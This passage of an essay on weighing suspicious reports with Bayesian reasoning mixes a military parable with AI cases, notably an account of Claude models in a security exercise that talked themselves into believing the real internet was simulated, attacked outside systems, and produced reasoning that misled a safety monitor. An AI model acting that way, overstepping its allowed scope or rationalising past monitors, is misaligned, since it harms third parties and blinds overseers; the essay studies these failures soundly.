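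The date should be an easy case, because nobody can use a finished model before its training has ended. Suppose a user tells a model that the current year is the one after its training cutoff, and the other figures are the same as in the fortress example, including a 5% chance that the user is a trickster. If the model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the year has changed, no number of news articles from that user can raise it above 1.87%. If it starts at 90%, the user's first message raises it to 99.4%. So a model can be quite suspicious of its users and still get the date right, provided it starts by assuming that time has probably passed.

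Startling news is harder to judge, because the model has no such reason to expect it. Price's lottery argument still helps. Any particular coup or assassination was improbable beforehand, but a hoaxer was also unlikely to choose that one from the thousands they could have invented. A model that has heard nothing for a year should also expect some surprises in the news.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

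On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to tell the model the date, as BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images. He then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model checked the headlines itself, accepted the date and apologised.

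Gemini 3 had some reason to discount the articles and images, since a user can forge them. Karpathy could not easily forge the results of the model's own search, so they served as independent evidence, like the report of the commander's scout. Such evidence could still correct the model's belief. Its first mistake was to underestimate the chance that the year had changed. It also found signs of forgery in what seem to have been genuine images, presumably because it already suspected forgery, and it counted that suspicion twice by treating the signs as further proof. The story comes from Karpathy's own posts about one conversation, so it does not show how often this happens.

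An earlier model went further. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes sharing a picture from his security camera. The model said the picture had the wrong year on it. He played along, and the model came to believe that it was in April 2024 and that he was somehow sending it information from 2025. It had accepted his evidence without revising the date. Others in the thread say that Google's consumer app gave the right date, and one suggests that the app has tools for finding it.

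Search did not always remove the suspicion. In February 2026 a user asked Gemini 3 Pro about current events and read its reasoning. When he asked about the US vice president hosting a podcast from the White House, the model found reports of it but reasoned that they were almost certainly simulated. Its instructions correctly gave the date as 12 February 2026, and it took this as further evidence that someone was testing it, although a real conversation on that day would have included the same date. The suspicion mostly wasted time, because the model decided to answer as though the scenario were real and nearly always gave a reasonable answer.

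One large test suggests that such suspicion caused few wrong answers. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news over two weeks in February 2026. They then classified the errors. One category was for cases where a model overrode the evidence it had found with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. That category accounted for 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and less than 10% of any other model's. But Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7% of the questions correctly, so it made this kind of error on only about 28 of the 2,100. Some of those errors may not have involved suspicion, since a model can also override a source because it assumes events went as they usually do.

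### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, *Wired* asked the free versions of several chatbots about it shortly before 9 am Eastern time. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, adds that ChatGPT attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. The AI search service Perplexity also got it wrong, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

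ChatGPT's answer sounds like Gemini's accusation against Karpathy, but it probably had a different cause. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when researchers at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so ChatGPT probably hadn't searched the first time. Searching is slow and expensive, so chatbots use automatic systems to decide when a question needs it. More coverage existed by the second attempt, but other chatbots had found enough on the first morning.

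Gemini saw evidence and rejected it, whereas ChatGPT seems never to have looked for any before explaining away the report with a remark about misinformation. Searching more often would fix ChatGPT's error, but it would not be enough for a model that thinks its search results are simulated.

Perplexity's error falls between the two. A spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", so, according to CJR, it spent less computing power on the question and may have relied on old data. The suspicion prevented the check that would have shown it to be wrong, much as the commander's fear of an ambush kept her from the gate. In general, though, the chatbots failed to find evidence far more often than they refused to believe it. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 71.5% of all errors to finding nothing useful or the wrong source.

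### Claude Mythos 5 and the real internet

Mistaking real events for a test can do more harm when a model acts on computer networks than when a chatbot gets the year wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Their instructions said that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The models had therefore received a false report from a source they had every reason to trust, and the evidence against it came from the network itself.

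One of them, Claude Mythos 5, wrote early on that its plan would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if it was on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, citing the computers' clocks, which showed 2026, and the fact that it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the websites' identities. But the authorities were genuine and the year was 2026. Like Gemini, it had taken a correct date as evidence that its environment was fake. It then published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran.

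The July report called the models' false belief "arguably" reasonable. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning had been biased, and that it should not have based such strong claims about what Claude believed on what Claude said.

The main evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers showed each response that Mythos 5 had received from the network to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the responses came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only three responses, or about 1%, as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

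This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The fresh copies were answering a direct question, while the original was working on a task and had no need to comment on every response. The original also knew about the instructions, which were good evidence for a simulation, and according to the July report, such exercises often include realistic details. But a model can think it is probably in a simulation and still recognise that a particular response is evidence against this, which Mythos 5 hardly ever did.

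Weak evidence adds up, unless an agent dismisses it piece by piece, as the commander did with her ledger of informants. If a model is 99% sure it is in a simulation, seeing 20 independent details, each 80% as likely to appear in a simulation as on the real internet, should lower its confidence to about 53%.

Mythos 5 tended to treat signs of reality as signs of a good simulation. After finding many real web domains, it wrote that it was in a very elaborate simulated internet. When security companies' scanners installed its software, it took the scanners for scripted actors. As with Warren and the quiet weeks of 1942, realistic details make an elaborate simulation more likely relative to a crude one, but they should still lower the total probability of a simulation.

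Researchers also paused the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% within a couple of hundred steps and was near zero when the model published the software, even though the evidence that the internet was real had been growing.

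### When the words change and the actions do not

If a mistaken belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by replaying the attack from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from 11% to about 88%. But it went ahead with the attack in about 45% of replays, with or without the new signs.

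This suggests that the model's talk of simulation was partly a rationalisation for something it was going to do anyway. Its answers under questioning also support this. When it admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to complete certainty 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less, although its only new information was that someone had asked. It also admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise.

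A model in the replays that writes that its target might be real may still think this very unlikely, which would make its actions less blameworthy. When researchers asked directly about real-world effects, the added signs raised the share of answers acknowledging such effects only from 10% to 17%, a difference that could be chance. But this is less of an excuse than it seems, because Mythos 5 had itself written that the plan would be wrong if the internet was real. Even a small probability of serious harm to strangers should have been enough to stop it.

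The model's beliefs about the target did affect its behavior when the evidence was explicit. When researchers inserted a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model's tendency to continue what it had started also mattered. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier.

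The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tools' output included some indication that the situation was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce unfounded descriptions.

The model's written reasoning also misled an AI monitor that reviews records for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on an interested party, the model itself, for the claim that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half.

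### A model that tested its surroundings

When its target went offline, another of the three models, which Anthropic used only for internal research, spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. The websites' certificates were genuine, but a well-known public file was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

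Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, while the model had read 31% of the same evidence that way. This gap is smaller than Mythos 5's, but the comparison covers only the period when the model was actively considering the question. In replays of that period, it reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. The model held evidence for reality to a much higher standard than evidence for simulation, so testing did not protect it from bias. When researchers pointed this out, it admitted at least some bias every time, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind and said the internet was real.

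The model had attacked outside systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped before anyone questioned it. In July Anthropic took this as an encouraging sign. When researchers later replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop looks more like luck. The real name did have some effect, because the model never stopped when researchers replaced it with an invented one.

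The model's reluctance to give up seems to have mattered more than its tests. In one set of replays, researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty. It then gave up every time within four steps of losing its target, before it needed to decide what was real. When they instead showed it unmistakable evidence of reality, it left the real targets alone but went looking for simulated ones, so it could still have made the same mistake again.

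The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly said that its target was a real company in 89% of answers, but this was not enough to stop it. It also said that it had permission to be there in 75% of answers. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to its behaviour, but a clear notice that access was forbidden stopped it.

When a model suspects a fiction, its behaviour also depends on what it thinks the fiction is for. In 2026 Google DeepMind researchers studied Gemini in invented scenarios, such as one where a clinic needs complete patient records for an audit but some data are missing. Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when it wrote that the scenario was a trap or a safety test, and more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a role-play without consequences. The researchers have no direct evidence that these interpretations caused the behaviour.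 But Mythos 5 also thought it was in an exercise without consequences, and a model that feared its honesty was being tested might have made the same factual mistake without doing any damage.

### Chatbots that believe the question

Many models accept false claims too readily. Suzgun and colleagues asked four of their six chatbots 100 questions about real news, each with one detail changed to make it false. One question asked what share of a policy plan the White House had carried out according to the Heritage Foundation, when the figure in the news story came from a different organisation. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy was 19% on these questions, compared with 88% or more on ordinary ones.

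These falsehoods were small and plausible, so the models had little reason to suspect them. The events that Gemini and ChatGPT denied were true but surprising. A model that judges reports mainly by how well they fit its expectations will make both mistakes, and making it more suspicious of surprises would not help it catch plausible falsehoods.

Gemini 3 Pro accepted the fewest false premises of the four models and also overrode its evidence most often. This fits the idea that guarding against one failure makes the other more likely, but four models are too few to establish it. Models that flagged more false premises did not always answer more questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% of the false premises but answered 70% of the questions correctly, because its searches often turned up the right facts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% but answered 46% correctly.

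In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave earlier models questions that only an untrustworthy document could answer, such as a piece of fan fiction about an invented government agency. They told the models to say "I don't know" if they had no reliable source. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the dubious answer nearly every time, even though all of them could say which sources were better when asked. Models that reasoned step by step did better, perhaps because they wrote down their opinion of a source before using it.

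### What developers have tried

The simplest fix for confusion about the date is for developers using Gemini to put the current year and the model's knowledge cutoff in its instructions. The year then has to be updated every January. A search tool or clock is better, if the model uses it and treats the result as real.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns more generally that the model may rely on its training when supplied information conflicts with that training, for example if someone tells it that crabs are fictional. The guide recommends telling the model to treat the supplied text as its only trusted source and not to use its own knowledge or common sense. This is useful for a developer who controls the text, but with text from strangers it would cause the opposite error, because the model would have to report a forged article as faithfully as a genuine one.

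Anthropic has looked for a remedy in training. Many of Claude's training tasks take place in simulations, so guessing that a task is simulated is usually right there. Anthropic thinks this may have biased its models towards guessing that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. If so, they learned a base rate from a sample that did not represent the outside world, as a reader of spy histories might. But the company found no definite cause, and milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

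Anthropic had more success with tasks it deliberately made impossible, where the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Researchers graded biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. A version of Mythos 5 that had more of this training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic had tried early tasks of this kind on Mythos 5 but left them out of the final model, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and it now calls leaving them out a mistake.

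Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, averaged below 2 on the same scale. In one set of replays, however, Opus 5 almost always went ahead with the internal research model's attack. In a simulated version of the incident, Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Both newer models did serious harm there only after saying that the environment was fake. They were right, so these results cannot show how often they would mistake the real internet for a fake one.

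## Evidence and policies that let an agent recover

Gemini 3 accepted the date through its own search, not through anything Karpathy showed it. An agent that suspects a trap needs evidence that the suspected deceiver did not choose. The commander can get such evidence from other people or by looking for herself.

### Three informants and who controls them

After her informant's report, she puts the probability that the garrison has gone at 1.8%, up from 0.1%, and he can add almost nothing by repeating himself. Then two more men arrive with the same news. If each of the three has a separate 5% chance of being a plant, every report multiplies the odds by 18.6, and her probability rises to 26% after the second report and 87% after the third. If one enemy controls either all three men or none of them, their reports count as one man speaking three times, and her probability stays below 1.9%.

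She usually won't know which of these is right. In the table below, each man still has a 5% chance of being a plant, and only the connection between them varies.

| Chance that one enemy runs all three or none | Probability that the garrison has gone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 1.9% |

Even a 1% doubt about whether the men are separate lowers her estimate by 29 percentage points. At a 10% doubt, a fourth man with the same story would leave her estimate at 14%, so she should spend her time finding out whether the first three know each other, who recruited them and who pays them.

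Perfect agreement can be a warning, whether it comes from several men or from one man repeating himself. Yirka (2016), reporting on the study by Gunn and colleagues, gives the example of a jury that hears many witnesses name the same person, when they may all share an error.

The new arrivals should also change the commander's opinion of the first man. After his report, she thought him 96% likely to be a plant. If the three are separate, this falls to 73% after the second man's report and 13% after the third's. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, describes this as later witnesses' agreement restoring the credibility that a witness lost by speaking first. In one of her examples, a lottery announcer's brother owns ticket 1 of 100, which is 75% likely to have won, but the announcer names ticket 2. The probability that she is telling the truth drops from 82.5% to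 55.6%, while the probability that ticket 2 won rises from 1 in 396 to the same 55.6%. When an unconnected witness who is right three times in four also names ticket 2, both probabilities rise to 99.7%.

Who benefits from a report also matters. In McGrew's other lottery, the draw is fair, but the announcer's brother has threatened to harm her unless she names his ticket. Her announcement is only 8% likely to be right if she names his ticket, but 83% likely if she names a different one. The commander should therefore pay special attention to a man who risks something by making his report, unless the enemy could have arranged that risk too.

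McGrew warns against using these results to excuse confirmation bias. A commander who doubts the first witness should still keep the report in case a later witness confirms it.

### Why two weak reports can be strong

Two reports together raise the commander's probability to 26%, though either alone leaves it below 2%. This result surprises most people. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2024) gives a medical version. One newborn in a hundred has a certain genetic trait. Of those who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The tests err independently. A newborn who tests positive on both has a 98.3% chance of having the trait.

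If s is the prior probability, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the probabilities after each signal alone, the odds after both signals are

[(1 − s) / s] × [φ₁ / (1 − φ₁)] × [φ₂ / (1 − φ₂)]

Each φ already includes the low prior, so multiplying their odds alone would count it twice. The first bracket cancels the extra count. For the babies, this gives 99 × 2.33 × 0.25, or about 58 to 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein put similar questions to students in New York and East Anglia, telling them only that the trait was very rare. In three versions of the question, 1% to 3% of the students gave a high enough answer. About 60% used a simple formula, such as averaging the two probabilities or taking the larger one. A commander who averaged would still put the probability at 1.8% after hearing from a hundred independent informants.

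*Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses* describes a related mistake, in which people consistently gave corroborating reports too little weight. In some contexts, they valued a highly reliable report less when a credible but less reliable one supported it. The commander's officers may therefore dismiss matching reports from three shabby informants as worthless.

Agreement between independent reports sometimes adds no support for a claim. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 1, any number of them also have a combined ratio of 1. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) discusses proofs that under certain conditions agreement between reports cannot make a claim more probable. Each independent witness's report must provide at least a little evidence on its own before their agreement can provide strong evidence.

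### Too odd not to be true

The formula seems to favour unlikely events, since a smaller s gives a higher answer. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss what they call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses are more convincing when they agree on something implausible. The soundness of this reasoning was disputed in 2002.

Erik Olsson attributed to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen the view that when two witnesses agree, the less probable their story was beforehand, the more confident we may be that it is true. Olsson argued that the opposite holds in the most straightforward case, and that the view is right only in special circumstances where the agreement is surprising. Bovens, Fitelson, Hartmann and Snyder replied that Cohen may not have meant quite this, that the witnesses in Olsson's model were not independent in the standard sense, and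 that there was much more truth in the view than Olsson allowed. Olsson accepted some of their improvements to his model but not their defence of Cohen.

The answer depends on what mistaken witnesses say. Suppose the garrison has gone to one of several equally likely villages. Two travellers have never met. Each has a 50% chance of knowing which village it is, and otherwise guesses.

| Villages | One traveller names a village | Both name the same village |
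|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 55% | 93% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 99% |

When there are more villages, a single traveller's report is less convincing but two matching reports are more convincing, because two travellers who were guessing would rarely pick the same wrong village out of a hundred.

Now suppose the question is whether a bridge has collapsed, and a traveller who doesn't know says "yes" half the time. Each "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 3, so two together have a ratio of 9. If a collapse was 50% likely beforehand, two "yes" answers raise that to 90%, but if it was 1% likely, they raise it only to 8%. Olsson is right in this case, because guessers are just as likely to agree when a collapse is unlikely as when it isn't.

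The dispute also covered how strongly agreement corroborates a story, as distinct from how probable the story ends up. Bovens and colleagues objected that Olsson's conclusion on this point depended on his choice of measure, and the figures for the collapse support them. Agreement raises the probability of the collapse by 40 percentage points in one case and 7 in the other, but it multiplies the odds by nine in both, and it multiplies the probability by a larger factor when the collapse was unlikely to begin with.

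As with the bridge, the commander should not trust two travellers more because the departure they report is so strange. But if both add, without prompting, that the garrison went to the same small village out of a hundred, their agreement is strong evidence, as long as nobody gave them the story. A 5% chance that the enemy sent both travellers with the same false village name would lower the 99% in the table to 82%.

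### A look from the air

Suppose the commander has an observation balloon. Its observer will see an empty fort with probability 0.9 if the fort is empty, and with probability 0.01 if it isn't. An empty view therefore has a likelihood ratio of 90, which raises her probability that the fort is empty from 1.8% to about 63% and lowers her probability that the informant is a plant from 96% to 37%. If the observer doesn't see an empty fort, her probability that it is empty falls to about 0.2%.

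Whether the flight is worth making depends on what she would do with the result. Say a correct advance gains 100, a wrong one loses 50, and staying in camp gains nothing. She should advance if the fort is more than one third likely to be empty. At 1.8% she stays. With the flight, she advances only if the observer sees an empty fort:

0.0183 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.9817 × 0.01 × 50 ≈ 1.65 − 0.49 ≈ 1.15

The flight is therefore worth about 1.15 to her, and she should send the balloon up if doing so costs less than that. The observer sees an empty fort on fewer than 3% of such flights, so she will probably learn nothing surprising.

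Asking her informant to repeat himself is worth nothing, because his answer can't raise her probability anywhere near one third. Consulting one more independent informant is also worth nothing by itself, because even if he agreed, her probability would be only 26%. Consulting two more is worth about 1.23, which is more than the balloon, but she would never start if she judged each enquiry separately.

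All this assumes that the enemy can't control what the observer sees. If an occupied fort would look empty more than about 3.4% of the time, an empty view would no longer justify an advance, and the flight would be useless. She should therefore not announce the flight, and should choose its hour by rolling dice, so that the enemy can't prepare for it. Bretthorst and Jaynes dealt with the same problem by giving away their programs, so that doubters could choose the data.

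She can also look for signs the enemy may not have thought to fake. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, criticise Heuer's procedure for comparing hypotheses because it tells analysts to discard evidence that barely distinguishes between them. A deceiver will forge or hide the strong signs, so the weak ones may be all that is left. Suppose the observer notices six small signs, such as a shutter left banging and weeds on the path to the well, each twice as likely if the garrison has gone as if it is still there. If the signs are independent, together they raise the commander's probability that the garrison has gone from 1.8% to 54%, whereas discarding each one as weak would leave it at 1.8%.

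### What would the trap have predicted?

The observer reports that the fort looks empty. An officer objects that the garrison is hiding in the cellars, as it naturally would in an ambush. If the commander accepts that an ambush would certainly have looked like this, the flight has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, and her probability that the fort is empty falls slightly, to 1.7%. On her original figures, it should be 63%. The difference comes entirely from how likely she thought it was, before the flight, that an ambushing garrison would hide so well.

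Before sending up the balloon, she can protect herself by writing down what she would expect to see if there were a trap. Heuer's checklist for analysts, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, gives similar advice. An analyst who thinks he already knows the answer should ask what would change his mind, then look for it. He should also name in advance the observations that would significantly change the probabilities. If the commander writes that an ambush would hide its men half the time, she learns before paying for the flight that she needs a different test.

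*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) takes up a proposal by Anne Ruth Mackor, who considered whether successful new predictions should count in favour of the prosecution's or the defence's story, as they do for a scientific theory. A story that predicts evidence risks being wrong, whereas one that someone adjusts after seeing the evidence is bound to fit it.

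She can still change the trap hypothesis after the flight, but each detail she adds multiplies its probability by the chance of that detail given everything already in the story. If she thinks the men would hide in the cellars one time in ten, keep their horses silent one time in five and bribe the shepherd one time in twenty, an ambush that includes all three is a thousandth as probable as an ambush in general. Adding cold chimneys lowers the probability very little further, because men hiding in a cellar will also have put out the kitchen fires. She should estimate the chance of each detail as she would have before she needed it to explain what she saw.

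Heuer sensibly tells analysts not to drop the deception hypothesis for lack of evidence, because a good deception hides the evidence. But he also says that the most likely hypothesis is usually the one with the least evidence against it. A deception hypothesis that could explain anything never has any evidence against it, so this rule would tend to favor it. Pope and colleagues reject the rule for intelligence work, where the evidence is uncertain and an opponent may have supplied it.

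A trap hypothesis that fits many possible observations has to divide its probability among them. If a trap would make twenty different scenes at the fortress equally likely, each has a probability of 5% under that hypothesis. If a simple departure would give the scene she actually finds a probability of 90%, then by Bayes' theorem, finding it multiplies the odds of a departure over a trap by eighteen.

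### Counting hoaxes and true surprises

Predictions should take base rates into account. Pope and colleagues repeat an example from Stech and Elässer, who study deception in intelligence work. Analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country, associate krypton with uranium enrichment and conclude that the country probably has a nuclear programme. But engineers also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines, and an oil-producing country has many pipelines. Suppose a programme was 5% likely beforehand, and the analysts would detect krypton 90% of the time if there was a programme and 60% of the time if there wasn't. Detecting the gas then raises the probability of a programme only to about 7%.

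Someone who fears traps may remember that hoaxers send astonishing reports and forget how often astonishing reports turn out to be true. To estimate what proportion are hoaxes, she needs to count both the hoaxes and the astonishing reports that proved true. She can't get either count from books about famous deceptions.

The commander can find out whether she is too suspicious by checking some of the reports she rejected. Suppose she has dismissed several hundred reports that she thought were each 1.8% likely to be true, and she investigates 100 of them. About two should turn out to be true. If eight do, she has probably been too suspicious, since chance would produce that many less than one time in a thousand if her estimate were right. She has to pick the 100 at random, because the reports that interest her may be unusually plausible. The work is tedious, but nothing else will alert her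 to misplaced suspicion, because rejecting a true report leads to no ambush or complaint.

### Policies that invite lies, and policies that discourage them

The 5% chance that an informant is a plant depends partly on what the enemy expects the commander to do. If the enemy knows she marches whenever a man tells her the fortress is empty, it will send more such men. Once 30% of informants are plants, the same report leaves her with only a 0.23% probability that the fortress is empty. Even a clear view of an empty fort from the balloon raises that only to 17%, which is too low to justify an advance.

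She therefore has to choose a rule for all reports of this kind before she knows who will bring the next one. Suppose she makes it known that she never advances on an informant's word alone. The enemy then gains very little by planting informants, so the policy makes reports more believable. If the share of plants falls to 1%, the next report of "abandoned" raises her probability that it is true to 8%, and an empty view from the balloon then raises it to 89%.

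The same reasoning applies to arguments. In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit a theory of colliding planets. Velikovsky's work convinced him, the rebuttals changed his mind, and the replies to the rebuttals changed it back. Alexander decided that a good enough writer could persuade him of anything about ancient history, so he would ignore the arguments and accept what most historians believe.

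This is correct if a false theory would have seemed as convincing to Alexander as a true one, because his being persuaded then has a likelihood ratio of 1. The historians' consensus is better evidence because Velikovsky did not control it. A specialist who can tell good arguments from bad ones should not copy Alexander within her own subject. Alexander also admits that the policy has a drawback. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to end up believing nonsense, but he thinks they are also the ones who discover that something everybody takes for granted is false.

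### Pascal's mugging

A deceiver who can't make his story more probable can claim that more is at stake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later published a version of it. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger asks for five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to kill a number of people too large to write down. The story is almost certainly false, but if the listener multiplies even a tiny probability by a large enough number of deaths, she should apparently pay.

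The informant can mug the commander in the same way. He tells her that the garrison left its treasury behind, so a correct advance would gain much more than 100. If she keeps the probability at 1.8%, any promised gain above about 2,700 makes marching at once worthwhile, even though he has given her no new evidence.

Laplace argued that larger promises should be less credible, because a liar has every reason to promise as much as possible. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different penalty. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so the prior probability that the listener is one of them should shrink in proportion to N. This penalty protects her from being fooled, but Yudkowsky pointed out that if N is large enough, it would also stop her from believing a true claim. She would have to keep disbelieving the stranger even after he tore open the sky in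 front of her, because no evidence a human could collect would overcome so small a prior.

A policy about action does less damage. An agent can refuse to pay in response to any unverified threat, because paying muggers attracts more of them, and still change her mind about a mugger's powers if she sees strong evidence, such as the sky opening. Large stakes can also be a reason to investigate. If the commander takes the promise of 2,700 at face value, marching at once is worth only about 0.3 to her, while sending up the balloon first is worth almost 44. If the man who reported the treasury is honest, he should not object to the delay.

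But she also needs to limit her checking. If she always spent more resources investigating bigger promises, the enemy could use up those resources by making big promises. She might set aside a fixed number of flights a month and, when too many reports come in, choose which to check partly at random.

### Firm limits and persuasive arguments

Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in its constitution for Claude, which was published in January 2026 and is used in training to explain how the model should behave. The constitution mostly relies on Claude's judgement, but it also lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should stay firm when it meets a seemingly compelling argument for doing one of these things, even if the argument is its own. It can grant that the argument is interesting and plausible and still decline.

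The constitution says that many people work hard and repeatedly to make Claude misbehave, using false contexts, impersonation and clever arguments. Repeated attempts are a good reason for a fixed rule. If a model judged every case on its merits and accepted only one false argument in 10,000, someone who tried 50,000 variations would be more than 99% likely to succeed. Persuasiveness is also weak evidence. Suppose that for every real emergency in which breaking the rule would be right, a thousand people invent one, and that the real and invented cases are equally persuasive. Then about one persuasive case in a thousand is genuine.

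Including the model's own arguments matters because a model can mislead itself without a deceiver. Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, so a limit that no longer applies once the model believes this would not have stopped it.

### The cost to true warnings

These policies also shut out people who are telling the truth. Stalin had a policy of not letting warnings provoke him, and the warnings were true. A strange argument may be the first sign of a discovery. Sometimes a real emergency will call for an exception, and Anthropic's constitution concedes that its limits may sometimes be wrong.

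An agent can refuse to act on a report and still believe it or check it. Over a million nights like the commander's, her informant says "abandoned" on 46,759. The table compares three ways of responding, using the original 5% chance of a plant and the original gains and losses.

| Policy | Correct advances | Ambushes | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance on every report | 855 | 45,904 | −2.2 million |
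| Ignore every report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send the balloon, advance if the fort looks empty | 770 | 459 | 54,000, less the cost of the flights |

A commander who never takes an informant's word can still use the balloon to confirm nine in ten true reports. A model that will not cross a limit can still tell a person that it finds the warning credible and that someone should look into it.

One weakness of this reply is that people and models tend to adjust their beliefs to fit what they have decided to do, as Mythos 5 seems to have done when researchers questioned it. A commander who has decided to stay in camp may round her 1.8% down, so she should write the figure in the log before she decides.

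The other weakness is that this can take too long. If the balloon is torn and the chance to take the fortress will be gone by morning, she spends the night in camp whether she half-believes the informant or ignores him. All she can do then is keep his report, so that when the next man arrives with the news, she starts from a probability of 1 in 55 rather than 1 in 1,000.
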